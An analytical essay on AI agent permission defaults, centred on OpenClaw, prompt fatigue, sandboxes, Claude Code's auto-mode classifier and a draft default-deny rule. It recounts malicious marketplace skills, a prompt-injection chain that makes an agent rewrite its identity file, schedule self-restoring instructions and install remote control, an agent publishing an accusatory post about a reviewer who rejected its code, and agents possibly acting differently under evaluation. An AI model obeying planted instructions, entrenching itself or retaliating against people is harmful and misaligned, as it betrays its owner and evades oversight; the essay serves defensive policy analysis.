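OpenClaw users can add "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that let the agent do new tasks. According to *Known Vulnerabilities*, attackers uploaded 335 skills carrying malware to ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, between 27 and 29 January. Most were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or using YouTube. A fake installation step put a program on the owner's Mac that stole saved passwords, browser logins and cryptocurrency wallets.

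Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 (12%) malicious. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 from two marketplaces, while Bitdefender counted nearly 900. There is no reliable count of how many people installed a malicious skill.

An owner who wanted a YouTube tool had asked for the skill, so the attack did not depend on the model making a strange decision. Two defaults made the attack worse. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills without a review, and the malware could then reach the owner's passwords and wallets, which a YouTube tool does not need. A sandbox would have limited the theft only if the installation step had also run inside it. The maintainers responded in early February by scanning skills for malware and blocking those they judged malicious.

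Zenity Labs, a security company, demonstrated a longer attack that starts with prompt injection. An agent reads a Google document with hidden instructions, which cause it to connect to a Telegram bot that the attacker controls. Through that bot, the attacker has the agent write new instructions into the file that defines its identity, where they survive a restart. A scheduled task restores those instructions every two minutes in case the owner removes them. Finally, the agent installs an ordinary remote-control program, which lets the attacker control the computer without the agent.

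The model made a mistake by obeying the document, but the mistake was serious only because of permissions that a new installation has by default. Under the project's strict configuration, the agent would have had no tool for editing the file, scheduling the task or installing the program, though the attacker might still have got it to send some embarrassing messages.

In *Agents of Chaos*, another widely reported test, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger also objects to this test, because the researchers gave the agents administrator powers, disabled the guardrails, allowed broad use of commands and used no sandbox, and in his view then presented the results as what users get by default. His objection is fair for the administrator powers and the guardrails, but OpenClaw's own documentation says that a new copy runs commands without prompts and outside a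 sandbox by default.

A smaller incident in February shows that permissions matter even without an attacker. An agent apparently running on OpenClaw offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who reviewed the change, turned it down. According to Simon Willison, the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion. It is unclear whether the agent's owner had approved the post or changed any settings beforehand. If the agent had needed approval to publish, the owner could have stopped the post before anyone else saw it.

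### How governments and employers reacted

Governments mostly responded with warnings. China's vulnerability database, NVDB, warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw. Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity focused on the software flaws and urged owners to install the fixes immediately. It also stressed how much of the computer the agent could reach. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a paper that covers OpenClaw's risks.

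These warnings left owners to secure their own agents, much like CISA's old advice to change default passwords. None of them appears to have required the maintainers to change a setting. That is understandable, since the program was free and had no company behind it at the time, and the maintainers were already releasing fixes. Steinberger had also been open about the risks and wrote that "most non-techies should not install this". But such a warning does little once a product is popular with non-technical users.

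Employers could go further than governments. The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot banned staff from using OpenClaw on their networks, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses to block it. A ban is crude, but it is easy to enforce on company machines, and employers don't have to decide which permissions would be acceptable.

There is less evidence of actual harm from the exposed copies than the headlines suggest. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) records confirmed attacks, data breaches and takeovers in several countries, but the entry is labelled as AI-generated and is not an official OECD view. A decoy system received its first probes within minutes, so break-ins are likely, but this doesn't show how many have occurred.

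### What businesses let their agents do

Companies choose many of their agents' permissions themselves, so surveys can show whether they make up for loose defaults. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work.

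While 84% of the managers said they could see how AI systems reached their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. Most (62%) agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Most respondents also prioritized restricting an AI system's access over foreseeing every possible attack. But when the survey asked for their two main controls, about a quarter chose a written definition of what an agent may do, making it the least popular answer. Instructions built into the AI ranked near the top, although prompt injection is designed to defeat them.

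Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio offers a plausible explanation for why agents keep broad permissions. Companies find it hard to predict what a new agent will need and don't want to break a useful one, so they plan to restrict it later and rarely do. The starting permissions then become permanent, as they did for many routers and databases.

Nandakumara also says that the organisation that switched the agent on is always responsible, never the vendor. That goes too far, at least for consumers in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive can make the developer pay for some of the damage a defective agent causes.

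It is unclear who paid for the survey. Illumio sells tools for restricting access inside company networks, so it gains if managers worry about this. Some questions are also likely to produce alarming answers. Three in four organisations reported an AI-related security issue "or warning sign", which could mean anything from a stolen database to an unusual log entry. The questions about approval and auditing are more useful because they cover what companies allow.

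Token Security found unauthorised copies of OpenClaw at 22% of its business customers, and Noma Security reported that 53% of its customers had given OpenClaw privileged access over a single weekend. Both companies sell protection against this sort of risk, and their customers are unlikely to be typical, so neither percentage can be applied to businesses in general. The gap between the figures also suggests that the companies counted different things. Still, together they make it hard to believe that OpenClaw stayed on hobbyists' spare computers.

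## Why people stop reading permission prompts

OpenClaw's maintainers have a point when they say that users turn off frequent approval prompts. A default-deny agent might ask for permission dozens of times a day. If its user learns to click "yes" without reading, the agent ends up with nearly the same permissions it would have had without the prompts, and the user has wasted time granting them. Microsoft ran into this problem with Windows Vista in 2007, and researchers have since measured it on phones, browsers and coding agents.

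### Windows Vista's prompts

Most Windows users used administrator accounts, which let any program change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) kept those accounts but made programs run with ordinary rights. When a program needed administrator rights, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. Other programs couldn't draw on the dimmed screen, so malware couldn't fake the prompt.

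Microsoft published data on Windows Vista's permission prompts in *User Account Control* (Fathi), a post by one of its vice presidents. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions (measured from logon to logoff, or 24 hours). They approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after Vista's first service pack. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one.

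A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the programs were presumably harmless and the user had often just started them. The 13% figure is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know why a Windows prompt has appeared can't tell a good request from a bad one.

UAC had more success with software developers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%. The share of sessions may have fallen partly because people installed less software as their computers aged, but Fathi mainly credits developers for rewriting programs so they no longer asked for administrator rights they didn't need. *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (Russinovich) explains that this was UAC's main purpose. Prompts on agents could similarly push toolmakers to request less access, even if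 few users read the prompts.

Microsoft tested two settings for permission prompts on users of a pre-release version of Windows 7. Half saw a prompt for every system change, and half saw one only when a program, rather than the user, tried to make the change. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan) reports that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. That happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions with the stricter setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware infections between the groups, but the trial may have been too small to detect one. DeVaan doesn't give the number of users or infections.

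Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows 7 defaulted to the setting with fewer prompts but let users choose the stricter one or turn prompts off. Windows' own components had caused about 40% of Vista's prompts, and many of them could now gain administrator rights without a prompt. The 29% figure in Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* comes from Microsoft's beta and internal testing.

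Other software could exploit this relaxation to gain the same rights without a prompt. Beta testers also complained that a program could switch UAC off without triggering a prompt, and Microsoft agreed to strengthen it. But the company refused to let users exempt their favourite programs, because Russinovich feared that developers would have their installers add their own programs to the exemption list and never fix them.

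### Phones and browsers

Early Android phones asked for permissions only once, before installing an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The team also met 25 users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 users the team could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

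Even fewer people understood the permissions than paid attention to them. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly. Of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it, three said they used to read it and had stopped. Still, a fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read.

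Browser warnings have a better record. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they continued to the website despite a warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
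| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and fake-site warnings were nearly always right, and most people obeyed them. Identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. Chrome repeated them on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue. Chrome users ignored the most common identity warning 82% of the time and a rarer one, about expired certificates, 57% of the time. They also dismissed the common one faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue.

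Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't seem to help. More people got past Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, than Firefox's, which took one. Clearer warnings may work better. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that recent design improvements had persuaded more people to obey.

People will heed a warning that is usually right and doesn't appear too often. Over roughly five weeks, Chrome users who saw any malware warnings saw about three each. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes, nearly all of them about harmless commands.

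### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an earlier report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% for Claude Code. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists some files.

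Many users stop answering prompts altogether. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic study behind that figure, attributes the rise to growing trust but adds that some users may just be adjusting the product to their taste.

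By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Many had also written a rule that allowed any command starting with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Microsoft had refused to allow such exemptions.

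Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. In an earlier lab study of browser warnings, described by Akhawe and Felt, more than 40% of participants said the lab setting had encouraged them to click through. People are probably more careful with their own files than the 13.6% suggests. The drop during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which was there from the start.

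Suppose an agent shows its user 100 prompts a day, and the user has a 2% chance of noticing a harmful one. Over a year of 250 working days, the user answers 25,000 prompts, which takes about 35 hours at five seconds each. If one prompt a month is harmful, the user will stop about one harmful action every four years on average. In any given year, there is a 78% chance that all 12 get through.

Even at the 17% refusal rate from early in the test sessions, the user would stop only about two of the 12. An attacker whose request is refused may also be able to reword it and try again. Fewer prompts would help, but most of the protection has to come from safeguards that work when the user isn't paying attention.

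### Limits that work without asking

When a default-deny agent lacks a permission, it can receive an error and look for another way to do the task instead of asking the user. A sandbox applies this idea to files and networks, so the user needs to decide only when the agent has to go outside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That would reduce the 100 prompts in the example to 16. The sandbox would also limit the damage from any harmful command that ran inside it, whether or not the user noticed it.

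Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. They can also leave gaps. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its file tools or outside tool servers, and Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company now argues for fixed limits on files, networks and commands instead of relying on prompts or the model's judgement alone. It had to revise its own designs after failures, including leaks through permitted network routes.

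### Reserving prompts for serious actions

Another approach is to let routine actions through and stop only those that would be hard to undo. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. A separate automated check, called a classifier, blocks any action that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

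The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. If the 12 harmful actions in the earlier example were similar to these commands, between one and two a year would get through, compared with nearly all of them under manual approval. Keeping the testers as a second check would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the classifier on records of real coding work with synthetic attacks inserted to fool it. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. The models themselves provided most of that protection, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with prompts off and no classifier. With its own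 reviewer agent switched on, OpenAI's Codex was vulnerable to 5.83% of the attacks, but OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

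Auto mode also reverses default-deny, because an action goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of design. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since auto mode lets its agents work for longer.

### Permissions for each task

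The remaining option is to work out what a task needs and grant only that. Agents can't be trusted to do this themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less powerful one would have worked. They propose granting agents extra permissions for a limited time and deducting each grant from a budget that the agent can see, but nobody has tested this yet.

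*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way of setting permissions from outside the agent. A small language model reads each task before the agent starts and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent receives a predicted permission only if its department is allowed to have it and company policy doesn't forbid the combination. Noyan trained the model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100.

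The evaluation measured how much unnecessary access the system removed, with riskier permissions counting up to three times as much. Compared with granting everything, limits by department alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%. These figures slightly overstate the system's performance because they also count permissions it removed by mistake.

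In 21% of the test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this rate below 10%, and none of the versions tested did. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, came close at 11% but granted more unnecessary access. An attacker who could alter the task description could also trick either model into granting too much access.

Real tasks are messier than Noyan's because users change their minds halfway through. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent could clear its memory and calculate new permissions for each follow-up request, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. The permissions may also be too broad. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) give the example of an instruction to send a summary to Alice that becomes a general permission to send mail. They would define permissions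 by their effects, such as which data may go to whom, but they haven't yet measured how well this works in practice.

If a system like Noyan's asked the user whenever a permission was missing, it would make at least 21 requests per 100 tasks, far fewer than if it asked about every command. But nearly all of these requests would be right to approve, because the task would need the permission the system had withheld. Users could therefore still get into the habit of approving whatever the agent asks for.

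## Could default-deny for agents be required and enforced?

Government agencies in at least six countries now advise people to restrict what AI agents can do, but none of them seems to require vendors to ship agents with those restrictions. A default-deny rule could require it. An inspector could check compliance with much of the rule on a new copy of an agent, about as reliably as compliance with a password rule, if ordinary software rather than the language model enforces the limits. Limits on sending data and spending money would be much harder to check.

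### What official bodies ask for

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST also asked for public comments on how to secure agents, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

NIST's publications this autumn are mostly groundwork. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. Inspectors will need shared terms like those in these documents, but NIST does not seem to have published a standard on what a new agent may do.

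The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, have been more direct. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. Each agent should have only approved tools and the fewest privileges its task needs, and it should not be able to change its own privileges. A person should approve any high-impact action, and designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

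The agencies also list "secure by default" practices, but they use the phrase to mean that an agent should stop and ask a person when it is unsure, and should fail safely when something breaks. The list does not include shipping agents with permissions turned off.

Most of the joint guidance concerns the permissions organisations grant. In one of its examples, a company tries to reduce friction by giving a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. A safer default from the vendor might not have helped, because the company chose to grant the access.

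*Agentic artificial intelligence*, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) wrote for organisations, makes least privilege the basic principle for managing agents' access. It recommends lists of permitted services and human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, sending messages or making payments.

AEPD's *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("Be careful what you entrust to it"), from October, gives users ten rules. It advises them to give an agent read-only access to one folder or calendar where they can, and to turn on confirmation before it sends, deletes or pays. They should also avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand what it covers, a warning that Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) put in its headline. The AEPD also notes that limits written into an agent's instructions guide it but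 are no substitute for permissions.

Much of this advice applies only "when the service allows it". *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) lists what the AEPD expects from providers, including permissions that users can understand, configurable confirmation for serious actions, and a way to stop the agent immediately. A vendor could offer all of these and still ship the agent with confirmation turned off, leaving users to find the setting themselves, as router owners once had to.

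Few people dispute the principle itself. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries. Its companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents' risks.

### What is binding

None of these documents binds a vendor. Five Eyes agencies describe their guidance as general material and accept no liability for it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a more recent American document on highly capable agents from NIST, NSA and CISA, is explicitly voluntary. The AEPD's guidance for organisations is not an enforcement ruling, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*.

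The law behind the AEPD's guidance *is* binding. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the AEPD applies the main duties of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to agents. One is data protection by default, which requires an organisation to ensure that it normally processes only the personal data it needs for each purpose. An employer could break this duty if its scheduling agent needed only a calendar but could read every mailbox in the company.

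This comes closer to a default-deny rule for agents than anything else now in force, but it has large gaps. It applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data, which is often the agent's buyer rather than its vendor. It exempts people who use an agent purely for their own household, and it does not cover an agent that deletes a company's source code. The customer may pay the fine while the vendor leaves its default unchanged, as with SlimPay's open database.

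The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add a duty on vendors in December 2027, though not for agents used only through a browser. No bill in the US Congress, the British Parliament or the EU seems to set an agent's starting permissions, but American states are considering so many AI bills that one of them may do so.

### An illustrative rule

The following draft is only an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. A vendor could supply an AI agent only if a new copy met five conditions:

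1. **Login.** Nobody can reach the agent over a network without logging in, using a credential that is unique to that copy or that the user has chosen.
2. **Workspace.** The agent cannot write, delete, send, pay or run commands outside a workspace the user has named, until the user grants that kind of action on a stated set of resources.
3. **Add-ons.** An add-on gets no permissions until the user grants them to that add-on.
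4. **No bypass.** No mode that skips these limits is on when the user first starts the agent, and no update turns one on.
5. **Enforcement.** Software outside the language model enforces the limits, and the agent cannot change them.

The workspace might be a single folder, with commands running in a sandbox that can reach only that folder. "Sending" would not include the agent's replies to its user or the text it passes to its language model, because the agent could not work without them.

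The words "a stated set of resources" are meant to stop vendors from putting an "allow everything" button on the setup screen. A user could let the agent delete files in the downloads folder or email three colleagues. Users could still grant broad access, but only one permission at a time.

A new installation of OpenClaw on an ordinary computer would probably pass the login condition, but it would fail the workspace condition because it can change files and run commands anywhere its user account can. OpenClaw's strict configuration would fail too, because it still lets the agent send messages through any service its owner has connected. An owner who connects WhatsApp to talk to the agent has not necessarily agreed to let it message all their contacts.

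The draft deliberately leaves reading unrestricted. An agent that needed permission to open each file outside its workspace would be tedious to use, and reading alone does no damage. But an agent that can read private files and reach the internet can leak them, so the draft relies on its limit on sending to prevent leaks.

### Testing a new copy

The password test needs two cameras and a few minutes. A test of the draft rule would take longer, and parts of it would be less certain.

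| Condition | Test | As easy to check as a password? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Connect from a second computer without a credential | Yes |
| No bypass | Check which mode is on after setup, a restart and an update | Yes |
| Workspace: files and commands | Order the agent's software to change a file elsewhere | Nearly, for an installed agent |
| Add-ons | Install a test add-on that tries to change a file elsewhere | Nearly, if the add-on is a program |
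| Enforcement | Replace the language model with a script | Yes if the inspector can replace the model, no otherwise |
| Workspace: sending and paying | Record all network traffic and try disguised routes | No |

The inspector would start with a clean computer, install the agent as an ordinary customer would, and accept the recommended choice on every setup screen. They would repeat this for each way of installing the agent, because defaults can differ, as they do in OpenClaw's ordinary and container versions. They would test the login by trying to connect from a second computer, and then through a proxy on the agent's own machine, which was how strangers got into some copies of OpenClaw.

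To test the limits on files and commands, the inspector would replace the language model with a short script that outputs forbidden tool requests, such as deleting a marked file on the desktop or turning off the agent's own limits. If the agent's software blocks them all, the limits don't depend on the model's judgement, and the inspector doesn't have to guess what a prompt injection might make the model do.

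One refusal per action is strong evidence but not proof, because the software might block a direct request to delete a file and miss one that goes through a shortcut inside the workspace. Flaws like this are ordinary in software, and security testers have long experience looking for them.

The inspector should also grant a permission, withdraw it, and try the action again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some systems check permissions only at startup, so an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow".

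Add-ons that consist only of written instructions are harder to inspect because they have no permissions of their own and work through the agent that follows them. The inspector can check that installing one did not widen the agent's permissions, but its instructions could still lead the agent to misuse permissions the user had already granted.

Sending is harder still because an agent can send data without an email tool. The AEPD describes an attack in which the agent loads an image from the attacker's server and hides stolen information in the image's web address. The surest way for a vendor to pass would be to block all outside connections until the user allows particular sites. That would also stop a new agent from searching the web, which many people would want on the first day.

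Payments raise a similar problem. An agent controlling a browser in which the user is logged in to a shop can buy something by clicking a button, and the software around the model may register only a click. To meet the condition, the vendor might have to treat control of a logged-in browser as a separate permission that is off by default, even if the user only wants to compare prices.

The inspector can't replace the model in a cloud agent because the model runs on the vendor's servers. Regulators could require vendors to provide a test version that accepts scripted requests, but the inspector would then have to trust that customers get the same software. Without a test version, the inspector can only send the agent tasks and see what it does.

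### What clean runs can show

If a limit depends on the model's behaviour, the inspector has to estimate how often the limit fails. If the agent breaks the limit in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

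If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the vendor can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 only about 4.9% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and below 0.001% takes about 300,000. The vendor would have to repeat the runs whenever it changed the model.

A failure rate below 1% can still let many attacks succeed if enough are attempted. Suppose a million people's agents each read 100 emails and web pages a day, and one in 10,000 of these contains a prompt injection. That makes 10,000 attacks a day. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 of them succeed every day, while at 0.001% one succeeds about every ten days.

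The same formula applies to published results. Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude's auto mode all failed. If the attempts were independent, they show a success rate below about 0.4% for attacks of that kind. If they were 72 different attacks tried ten times each, the evidence could be closer to 72 independent runs, and the limit would be about 4%.

Attackers search for texts that work rather than choosing them at random. If one malicious text in 10,000 always works on a particular agent and the rest never do, an inspector who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker can keep searching until they find it, then use it much like a universal default password on every copy of the agent that runs the same model.

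The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which could include during an inspection. They also say that current tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and reproduce real conditions poorly, which can make reliable validation nearly impossible.

Behavioural tests can still catch bad products, because a single reproducible failure shows that the agent can break the limit, but they can't show that a limit is secure. For this reason, the draft's enforcement condition would not let a vendor meet the rule merely by training the model to behave well.

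### Vendors that change defaults overnight

A cloud vendor can change an agent's defaults for every customer in a day, whereas a camera's default password stays the same after it leaves the factory. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so a certificate issued in July would no longer have described the product new customers got.

The remedy is to test often, which costs little when the tests are scripted and the product is sold by subscription. The AEPD recommends that organisations keep a fixed set of tests with known correct results and rerun them when a system changes. A regulator could run such a set every week on 50 popular agents, or 2,600 runs a year. The UK's regulator completed about 100 product assessments in its latest reported year.

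A vendor may also give different customers different defaults, as Microsoft did when it tested two prompt settings on Windows users. If 10% of new customers got an unlawful setting, an inspector with one test account would have a 90% chance of missing it. With 29 separate accounts, that chance would fall below 5%. The accounts would have to look like those of ordinary customers, because a vendor that recognised them could show the inspector a safer product.

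Frequent tests also allow smaller fines. Suppose a broad default wins a vendor 20,000 extra subscribers who each pay $240 a year, or $4.8 million in total. If the regulator catches one such breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $48 million to make the breach unprofitable. If it catches nearly all of them, a fine a little above $4.8 million is enough. But the regulator has to impose the fines, and the UK's regulator published no penalties in the first 23 months of the country's password law.

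When a vendor violates a default-deny requirement, the regulator can name in its order the condition the vendor broke and the action the agent took. That avoids the vagueness that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD.

### Free software and foreign makers

If volunteers give an agent away, there may be no seller to fine. Fining the volunteers would do little good even where the law allowed it, because anyone could still copy the last version of the code. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for agents' risks as shared by developers, the organisations that use agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. So a rule could apply to any of these that makes money from supplying a working copy.

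Hosting companies are the most promising target for regulation. Many people run OpenClaw on a rented server, and a company that offers a ready-made image of the agent is selling a product with default settings. The law could require that image to meet all five conditions. Outdated or altered images were one reason so many databases stayed open.

Hosting companies could also block outside connections to an agent's default port until the customer asks to open it. This would help even if the customer had installed the agent from its public code. It would not cover agents running on laptops or limit what an agent does with its permissions.

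App stores can refuse to list an agent that fails the test, wherever its maker is based. This would work best on phones, where most people get their software from one or two stores. On computers, people can download an agent directly from its maker's website, and a maker with no office or assets in the country may ignore a fine. A regulator can pursue the importer of a physical product, but downloaded software often has no importer.

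Companies that sell access to language models also have some leverage, because many free agents depend on a paid model. They could make safe defaults a condition of use. They would struggle to check compliance, since they see the text an agent sends but not necessarily how the user's computer restricts the agent. A user could also switch to a model that runs on their own hardware.

Procurement is probably the easiest place to start. A government department can refuse to buy agents that fail the draft rule without a new statute, including cloud agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Pillsbury expects the standards from NIST's initiative to influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, so a voluntary standard may have some force. However, a vendor could sell a safe version to governments and a looser one to everyone else, and a hobbyist running OpenClaw on a laptop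 would see no change.

### Users who turn the protection off

The draft rule would let people give an agent as much access as they like, just as California's password law lets owners take full control of their devices. A ban on loosening an agent's settings would be impossible to enforce on a private computer, and a researcher who runs an agent on a spare machine with nothing on it may have good reasons to remove every limit.

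A bigger concern is vendors that push users to opt out of the default. Willis's account of bank overdrafts suggests that a vendor with daily access to its customers can undo a default it dislikes. An agent could start each session by reminding the user that it would work faster with full access. The draft does not prevent this, and a ban on "encouraging" users would be hard to apply because a vendor also has to explain what its permissions are for.

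A simpler measure would require large vendors to publish the share of new users who still have the original limits after 30 days, and which permissions the others have granted. If 95% had granted everything within a day, the regulator would know that the default was only a formality. This measure depends on vendors collecting data about users' settings, and a free agent that runs on a user's own machine may collect none.

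In a workplace, the employer can lock the settings. If the employer relies on staff to approve an agent's actions, the AEPD wants it to audit regularly whether that supervision works, and to give staff enough time and information for each decision. An employer could check whether the supervision works with the kind of test Anthropic ran on its paid testers.

### Arguments against a mandate

A new agent that can't search the web or send an email will disappoint the people who install it. Suppose each new user spends two and a half minutes granting five permissions. At £20 an hour, that time is worth about 83p per user. If the rule spared one user in 500 a £500 data recovery, it would save £1 per user, which is more than it costs. But nobody seems to have measured how often new agents cause such losses, so this calculation shows only how large the benefit must be to outweigh the cost of users'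 time.

Repeated permission requests, which would have occurred in about a fifth of Noyan's test tasks, would be a greater burden than the initial setup, and people learn to approve them without reading. The draft addresses this by letting the agent work without asking inside a workspace. That suits programming and document work much better than managing an inbox, where nearly every useful action affects something outside the workspace.

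A more awkward objection is that the rule could ban something safer than its replacement. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that was far better than people at stopping the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But the classifier is a model, so auto mode alone would not satisfy the enforcement condition. If vendors responded by returning to constant prompts, users could be worse off.

However, the draft does not require prompts. A vendor could sandbox the agent and let a classifier judge its actions there, so the user would decide only when the agent needed to go outside the sandbox. The objection still has some force for vendors whose agents work mostly outside any sandbox, and a regulator should look at the evidence on classifiers before rejecting their use.

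Compliance would be hardest for small developers. Running the test is cheap, but building limits that work on Windows, Macs and Linux takes skilled engineers, and large companies have more of them. Small developers could use existing containers, as OpenClaw's optional sandbox does. A rule could also give them longer to comply, but a small project can gain a very large number of users before anyone has checked its settings, as OpenClaw did in its first few months.

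Any detailed rule will also become outdated. The Five Eyes agencies call the relevant standards immature, and some agents already create other agents to handle part of a task. The draft doesn't specify whether a second agent inherits the first one's permissions, and a vendor could exploit that gap. A legislature could put the details in regulations that are easy to amend, as the UK did with passwords. It could start with the conditions on logins, add-ons and bypass modes, since these depend least on how an agent works.

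A mark of compliance could give people false confidence. They might grant an agent access to their bank account because it has the mark, although the test covered only what the agent could do before they granted anything. The AEPD warns organisations about "checkbox security", which means piling up measures without evidence that they work. A regulator could reduce this risk by describing the result narrowly, for example as "starts with limited access", and by never calling an agent "safe", though some buyers would still read too much into the mark.

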